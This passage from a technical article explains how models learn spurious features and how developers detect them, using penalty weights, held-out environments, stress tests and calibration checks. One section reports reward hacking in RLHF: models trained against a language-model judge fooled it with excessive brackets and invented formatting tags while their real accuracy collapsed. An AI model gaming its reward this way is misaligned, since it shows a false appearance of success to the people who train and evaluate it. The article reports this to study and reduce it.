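No λ removes both effects. At λ = 75, Sandler's name barely affects how the model classifies positive reviews, but Freeman's name still causes a 12-point drop on negative ones. At λ = 100, the drop for Sandler is negative, meaning his name makes positive reviews easier to classify, so both names push the model towards "positive". The average of the two drops keeps falling, to 4.9 points at λ = 100, which makes the model look more invariant than it is. Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that the language model already had unequal associations with the two names, so one penalty weight suppresses them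 at different rates.

### The divergence penalty in reward training

Developers also use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that score highly on a learned reward. The reward only approximates what people want. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\tilde R\big]-\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the original and R̃ is the imperfect reward. At the optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(R̃/λ). Suppose a worthless trick answer has a probability of 0.1% at first and scores 2 points more than all the others. Its probability becomes 0.7% at λ = 1 but 96% at λ = 0.2.

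Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured this on school mathematics problems. In some runs, the reward came from a rule that checks the final answer, and in others it came from a small language model acting as judge. The table shows the true accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

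| | Rule-based reward | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 75.7% | 67.8% |

Removing the penalty did no harm when the reward was rule-based, but when a judge scored the outputs, models learned to fool it, for example with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation, which favours flat solutions, did best in both cases, although Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could also favour a flat solution that exploits the reward.

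This failure can occur without a change of environment, because the reward is mistaken and the model can score highly while giving wrong answers to the problems it trained on. On ColoredMNIST, by contrast, the training signal is noisy but does not favour wrong answers, and the colour-based model fails only when the link between colour and label changes. More varied training environments could expose the reliance on colour, but would not by themselves correct a judge that rewards the same trick in every environment.

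The KL penalty doesn't correct the judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as a last-resort hedge that limits how far the model can move, and notes that some recent large-scale training omits it. The penalty can also preserve the original model's weaknesses. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty weight λ to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it kept the model close to its starting point, which was worse than what training would otherwise have reached.

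## How can a spurious minimum be detected before deployment?

When training ends, a developer can check the training loss, the penalty and the accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. A colour-based model can do well on all three. As earlier sections showed, its training loss can be lower than the invariant solution's, and its penalty can be zero or close to it.

Validation accuracy can favour the wrong model. Colour predicts the label better than shape in the held-out images too, so choosing the most accurate model means choosing one that relies on colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy often do badly in the test environment, and attributes much of this to spurious correlations in the validation data.

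*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two saved models disagree on even one input, no selection rule based only on the training environments can always pick the model with the best test accuracy. The proof uses a test environment that consists entirely of that input, where either model's prediction could be the right label and the training data cannot show which. The theorem allows any test environment, so a rule may still work for a known kind of shift.

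Detecting a spurious minimum requires extra information, such as data from another environment, edited inputs or group labels. Loss-landscape measures are a poor substitute. Sharpness on pooled data does not reliably distinguish spurious minima from robust ones, and loss barriers and consistency scores do not identify which feature a model uses.

### Held-out environments

The most direct test is to keep a labelled environment out of training and measure the model there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared three ways of choosing a model on the seven image datasets of their DomainBed benchmark:

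- **Training-environment validation** keeps the model with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-out validation** leaves out each training environment in turn, averages the accuracy on the omitted ones, and retrains on all of them with the best settings.
- **Test-environment validation** uses labelled examples from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not accept it as a valid benchmark method. They allowed each algorithm 20 looks at the test data and no early stopping.

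They hid each environment in turn, tried 20 random settings per algorithm, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments.

| Selection rule | ColoredMNIST, ERM | ColoredMNIST, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 52.0 | 51.8 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
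| Leave-one-out validation | 34.2 | 36.3 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
| Test-environment validation | 58.5 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

On ColoredMNIST, IRM has an advantage of nearly 12 points when the developer can use the test environment to select a model, but none with ordinary validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that an algorithm without a model selection rule is incomplete. Chen and colleagues' PAIR-s, described earlier, is one attempt at such a rule.

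The 52% average probably includes a much worse result for one environment. When the hidden environment is one where colour usually matches the label, the training data include the reversed environment. Colour then matches the label in only about half the training data, so ERM has to use shape and can reach 75%. When the reversed environment is hidden, ERM uses colour and gets about 10%. The average of 75, 75 and 10 is 53.3, close to the 52% average.

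Leave-one-out validation does even worse on ColoredMNIST, probably because the dataset has only three environments. One is held out for testing and another for validation, so each candidate trains on a single environment.

IRM's small lead in the bottom row also comes entirely from ColoredMNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM is ahead by about 1.8 points even with test-environment validation. The published version of the study covers fourteen algorithms, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that none beats ERM by more than one point on average.

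More recent comparisons are mostly similar. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) finds that no alternative objective significantly beats ERM overall and that several do significantly worse in one of its two settings. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on data that combine, for example, video and sound. They describe the gains over ERM as marginal, but the best method for motor-fault diagnosis reached 78.2% against ERM's 69.9%. The rankings were unstable, and one of the strongest methods for recognising actions did slightly worse than ERM on motor faults.

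Many benchmarks don't test for spurious features, so these results do not show that ERM avoids them. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that ColoredMNIST is the only DomainBed dataset with explicit spurious correlations built in. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more broadly that ERM often outperforms other methods because the test data lack shifts that make spurious features harmful.

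A team's own held-out environment can have the same weakness. If colour usually matched the label there too, the colour-based model would have the lower loss and the team would choose the wrong model. A held-out environment can reveal reliance on a feature only if the feature's relationship to the label is different there.

### Repeated seeds and stress tests

D'Amour and colleagues call it "underspecification" when one training procedure produces models that perform similarly in validation but behave differently under distribution shift. To test for it, a developer trains several models that differ only in their random seed, checks that their validation accuracy is similar, and compares them on stress tests, which are datasets where a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. BERT models that were about equally accurate on ordinary data showed large differences on HANS, a stress test for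 the shared-words shortcut.

Training with only a handful of seeds may not reveal a spurious minimum. In the experiment by Juneja and colleagues, 12 of 100 text classifiers fell into the group that relied most on shared words. If each new run had a 12% chance of falling into that group, the chance that none did would be 53% with five runs and 8% with twenty.

Agreement between seeds is weak evidence of invariance, because every run may learn the same shortcut. In DomainBed, ERM's average accuracy on ColoredMNIST varied by only about 0.1 points between repetitions, even though the model almost certainly relied on colour whenever the reversed environment was held out of training.

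Average accuracy can also hide the failure. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* uses a gradient-based search to find coherent subsets of shifted test data where higher accuracy on ordinary data no longer goes with higher accuracy on shifted data. Stress-test results are therefore more useful when reported by group than as a single average.

Reporting worst-group accuracy requires labels for the suspected attribute. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) argues that choosing a model by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group labels. This is a fair objection to a benchmark comparison, but a team preparing to deploy a model has no reason to ignore labels it already has.

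### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can test counterfactual invariance directly by editing the suspected feature. On ColoredMNIST, this means recolouring held-out digits and measuring how much each output changes. The test doesn't need labels, but it does need a reliable way to edit the feature.

A model's outputs are more informative than its predicted classes. In the two-bit counterexample to IRMv1, recolouring a digit changes the model's confidence but not its predicted class, so a test that counts changed predictions would miss the model's dependence on colour.

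If counting changed predictions is the only option, the sample size limits how low a rate of change the test can establish. With no changes in 300 randomly chosen images, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Reporting each direction of the edit separately also helps, because an average can hide opposite effects, as it did with the actors' names in film reviews.

Developers can also plant a known spurious feature and see whether a training method learns to ignore it. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes such a test on medical data, with artificial correlations that reverse in the test environment. When the correlation was extreme, ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Other methods did better, but still far worse than a model trained without the added correlation. With weaker correlations, they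 had no significant advantage over ERM.

The same experiment shows that high accuracy can mislead. A reference model called OracleID did exceptionally well in the reversed environment because it relied completely on the reversed correlation, so it would fail wherever the correlation changed again.

Interventions test only the features that somebody thought to change. An edit may also be incomplete, as when replacing the pronouns in a biography leaves a gendered first name in place. Or it may leave visible traces, and these could change the output instead of the feature being tested.

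### Do the environments differ enough?

A penalty can use only the differences between the training environments, so it is worth measuring them first. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, define environment separation as

$$\gamma=\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\Big[\max_j\big(\max_e\mu_{e,j}(x)-\min_e\mu_{e,j}(x)\big)^2\Big]}$$

Here $\mu_{e,j}(x)$ is the average value of spurious feature j in environment e, among examples whose invariant features equal x. In the two-bit task, the average colour for a given shape has magnitude 0.4 in one training environment and 0.3 in the other, so γ is 0.1.

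Computing γ requires knowing which features are spurious. The practical diagnostic does without this knowledge. The developer trains an ERM model, takes the features from its second-to-last layer, and computes the correlation $\hat\rho_j^{(e)}$ between feature j and the label in each environment. The diagnostic is the median range:

$$\hat\gamma=\operatorname{median}_j\Big(\max_e\hat\rho_j^{(e)}-\min_e\hat\rho_j^{(e)}\Big)$$

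A small value suggests collecting more varied environments before trying stronger penalties. The next table compares this diagnostic with worst-group accuracy in two versions of each dataset. (Their ColoredMNIST has less label noise than the original, since some accuracies exceed 75%.)

| | Diagnostic, low and high diversity | ERM, low and high | IRM, low and high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | 0.12, 0.45 | 54%, 76% | 61%, 84% |
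| CelebA | 0.18, 0.38 | 76%, 89% | 82%, 90% |
| Waterbirds | 0.22, 0.42 | 68%, 84% | 74%, 86% |

This is weak evidence for the diagnostic, although Zhou and colleagues present it as support. ERM improves about as much as IRM or more, even though it does not use environment labels. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the "high diversity" version also has a much weaker shortcut, which makes the task easier for any method.

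Sampling noise can also make the diagnostic positive when the environments don't differ. It measures 0.12 for the low-diversity ColoredMNIST environments, although their true separation is zero. For two identical environments with 100 examples each, sampling noise alone gives a median range of about 0.1. Shuffling the environment labels and recomputing the diagnostic would give a baseline for comparison.

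If only 10 of 500 learned features respond to colour, the median range may be near zero even though colour varies a lot. The list of the largest ranges is therefore at least as useful as the median.

Even a large separation may leave some combination of features unchanged, such as the sum of the two features in the earlier hospital example. Zhou and colleagues detect this with the matrix

$$\mathcal F=\sum_{e<e'}(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})(\mu_e-\mu_{e'})^\top$$

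where $\mu_e$ lists the shifts in environment e. For the two hospitals, with shifts of (1, 2) and (2, 1), its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero belongs to the sum. As in the linear result of Rosenfeld and colleagues, ruling out every such combination takes more environments than there are spurious dimensions.

### How much data does recovery need?

Suppose the label depends on k invariant dimensions out of d, and m environments change how the label shifts the others. For linear models with normally distributed data, Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed per environment scales as

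$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}$$

Every method has a substantial worst-case error with fewer than n\*/2 samples, but with more than 2n\* samples, at least one method recovers the invariant dimensions with an error that shrinks as the data grow. Halving γ quadruples the amount of data needed. Two environments with γ = 0.4 therefore need one-sixteenth as much total data as eight environments with γ = 0.1, provided that both sets vary in every spurious direction.

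The formula is better for comparing data-collection plans than for setting a target, because its constant is unknown. The simulations do not fully test the formula. They use 20 dimensions, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments, but the theorem's condition requires at least 17 environments.

Even with enough data, finding the invariant solution may be impractical. Zhou and colleagues construct a problem in which the label depends on a hidden combination of a few variables among many. Each environment also includes a spurious variable, whose link to the label differs between environments. Exhaustive search finds the hidden combination from a number of examples polynomial in the problem size, but takes exponential time. Any polynomial-time algorithm that came close to finding it would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that Zhou and colleagues assume is hard.

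The result depends on that assumption, which is motivated by known hard problems but not derived from them. The hidden combination would be just as hard to find without the spurious variable, which is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes. A developer's failed search for an invariant model therefore does not prove that the data contain no invariant signal. In separate simulations, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method.

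### Is the invariant feature there but unused?

A network may have learned shape in its internal layers while its last layer still relies on colour. Deep feature reweighting, a method Kirichenko and colleagues proposed in 2023, can check for this. The developer freezes the internal layers and trains a new last layer on data with the same number of examples from each group.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, describe a version that uses the validation set:

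1. Split the validation set in two, keeping the group proportions.
2. Draw ten group-balanced samples from one half, train a last layer on each, and average them.
3. Choose the strength of the ℓ2 penalty by worst-group accuracy on the other half.
4. Repeat the balanced sampling with the whole validation set.

If retraining the last layer on a group-balanced sample sharply raises worst-group accuracy on separate test data, the network already had the invariant feature and the old last layer underused it. For example, Zhang and colleagues' frozen rich features contained shape, but ERM still relied mostly on colour. If accuracy stays low, the feature may be missing, tangled up with others, or too hard to learn from so few images. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 13 images, so a balanced sample has only 52 across the four groups.

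The retraining data must also include examples where the spurious feature conflicts with the label. Lubana and colleagues retrained the last layer on images without the box, so the retraining did not penalize using the box, and the network kept relying on it.

*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, 2022) distinguishes four sources of error: underfitting the training set, a representation that does not separate the test classes, a mismatch between the representations of training and test data, and a classifier that is not invariant. Retraining the last layer mainly addresses the fourth.

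Holstege and colleagues also show why an ordinary linear classifier, or probe, may underuse a feature. Whitening rescales and rotates the network's features so that they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. In these coordinates, the ℓ2 penalty on an ordinary probe is

$$\tau\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the original variance in direction k, $v_k$ is the probe's coefficient there and τ sets the penalty's strength. For the same effect on the output, a direction with variance 25 costs 1/25 as much as one with variance 1. An ordinary probe therefore favours whatever varies most, which is often a simple feature such as the background. A probe fitted to the whitened features has no such preference.

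In the synthetic example, the spurious feature is five times as large as the invariant one and matches the label 90% of the time. With more noise features than examples, the theorem gives a whitened probe an effect of about 0.97 for the invariant feature and 0.02 for the spurious one. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds and also improved it significantly on CelebA. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the negation words may not be a high-variance feature.

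Whitening doesn't require group labels, but measuring worst-group accuracy does. Whitening would not help in the two-bit task because shape and colour already have the same variance.

### Calibration in each environment

A model is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with 80% confidence, 80% are correct. If it relies only on invariant features, a given confidence should mean the same accuracy in every environment, even if the model is overconfident everywhere. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence:

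$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is how many of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. The test needs labelled held-out data from each environment. Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, used the variance of ECE across environments to compare versions of IRM. IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the representation to IRMv1, and IRM Game averages separate classifiers trained for each environment. The table shows results averaged over rotated digits, PACS and VLCS.

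| | Test accuracy | Variance of ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 17.0 |

Methods with similar accuracy differ widely in calibration, so checking accuracy alone can miss poor calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma consider IB-IRM the most consistent method, although IRM Game has slightly lower variance in this table. The rankings change between datasets, and each result uses three seeds. On ColoredMNIST, ERM was much worse calibrated in the test environment than in training, and raising the IRMv1 penalty weight improved test calibration.

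However, a predictor that relies on a spurious feature can have equal ECE in two training environments. In the two-bit task, the ERM predictor's ECE is 4.3% in both, but 64% when colour is reversed. The predictor is underconfident where colour matches the label 90% of the time and overconfident where it matches 80% of the time, but ECE doesn't show this difference because it discards the sign of the error.

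A predictor that is calibrated on the pooled data from two equally large environments always has the same expected calibration error (ECE) in both, because the errors in each bin must cancel. The ECEs therefore match even when the errors have opposite signs in the two environments. Yoshida and Naganuma avoid this problem by assuming that models are overconfident everywhere. A safer test compares the signed gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin across the environments.

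Comparing expected calibration error (ECE) across training environments can reveal failures that comparing accuracy would miss. In the IRMv1 counterexample, the colour-based solution has 90% accuracy in both training environments, but its ECE is 1.5% in one and 4.0% in the other.

Calibration should not be the only criterion for choosing a model. When Liu and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the lowest expected calibration error in the training environments, they got the untrained network in 94.4% of runs on OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects. Average accuracy in the test environment was 2.55%. An untrained network is well calibrated because its confidence and accuracy are both close to zero.

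An earlier rule by Wald and colleagues (2021) sets a minimum accuracy first. Liu and colleagues kept only checkpoints within half a point of the best validation accuracy, then ranked those by the quality of their predicted probabilities. Across 360 runs, this slightly improved calibration in the test environment, but the 0.2-point gain in accuracy was within the noise.

### An order of tests for two training environments and one in reserve

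Suppose a team trains on two ColoredMNIST environments and holds out the reversed one. The figures below are for the two-bit ERM predictor. The team runs the easier tests first and saves the held-out environment for last, because it can serve as an untouched test only once.

1. **Set the rules.** Lock away the reserve and write down what will count as failure, such as a loss more than 10% above the training average. Leave-one-out validation is not an option, since it would leave a single training environment.
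2. **Measure diversity.** Train an ERM model and list how much each feature's correlation with the label differs between the two environments. Here the difference is 0 for shape and 0.2 for colour, which makes colour the main suspect. If no feature exceeds the baseline from shuffled environment labels, the next step is to find more varied data, because the penalty has too little to work with.
3. **Train several candidates.** Use ERM and a range of penalty weights, with at least five seeds each. Discard models that barely predict anything, but don't rank the others by validation accuracy.
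4. **Edit the suspected features.** Recolour held-out training images and compare the outputs. The ERM predictor's output falls from 0.889 to −0.308, so it fails. Choose the penalty weight by this test, among models that still predict the label clearly better than guessing.
5. **Compare calibration.** Check the signed gaps in each bin. The ERM predictor is underconfident in one environment and overconfident in the other, so it fails here as well, despite its equal ECE.
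6. **Diagnose failures.** Retrain the last layer on a sample with equal numbers of each combination of label and colour. If that works, the network already knows shape and the team can keep the new layer. If it doesn't, the network probably needs richer features or more data. Starting penalised training from a network that already uses shape, as Zhang and colleagues did, can show whether training pulls it back towards colour.
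7. **Open the reserve.** Run the chosen model and the ERM baseline on it once, with results for each seed and group. The ERM predictor's loss is 0.985, against 0.375 for the invariant one.

If the chosen model fails the final test, the team can use the reserved environment as a third training environment, but must then reserve a new one for the final test. Passing is evidence about only one reversal of one feature. A model that relies on a second spurious feature would still pass every step if that feature behaves the same way in all three environments and nobody edited it.
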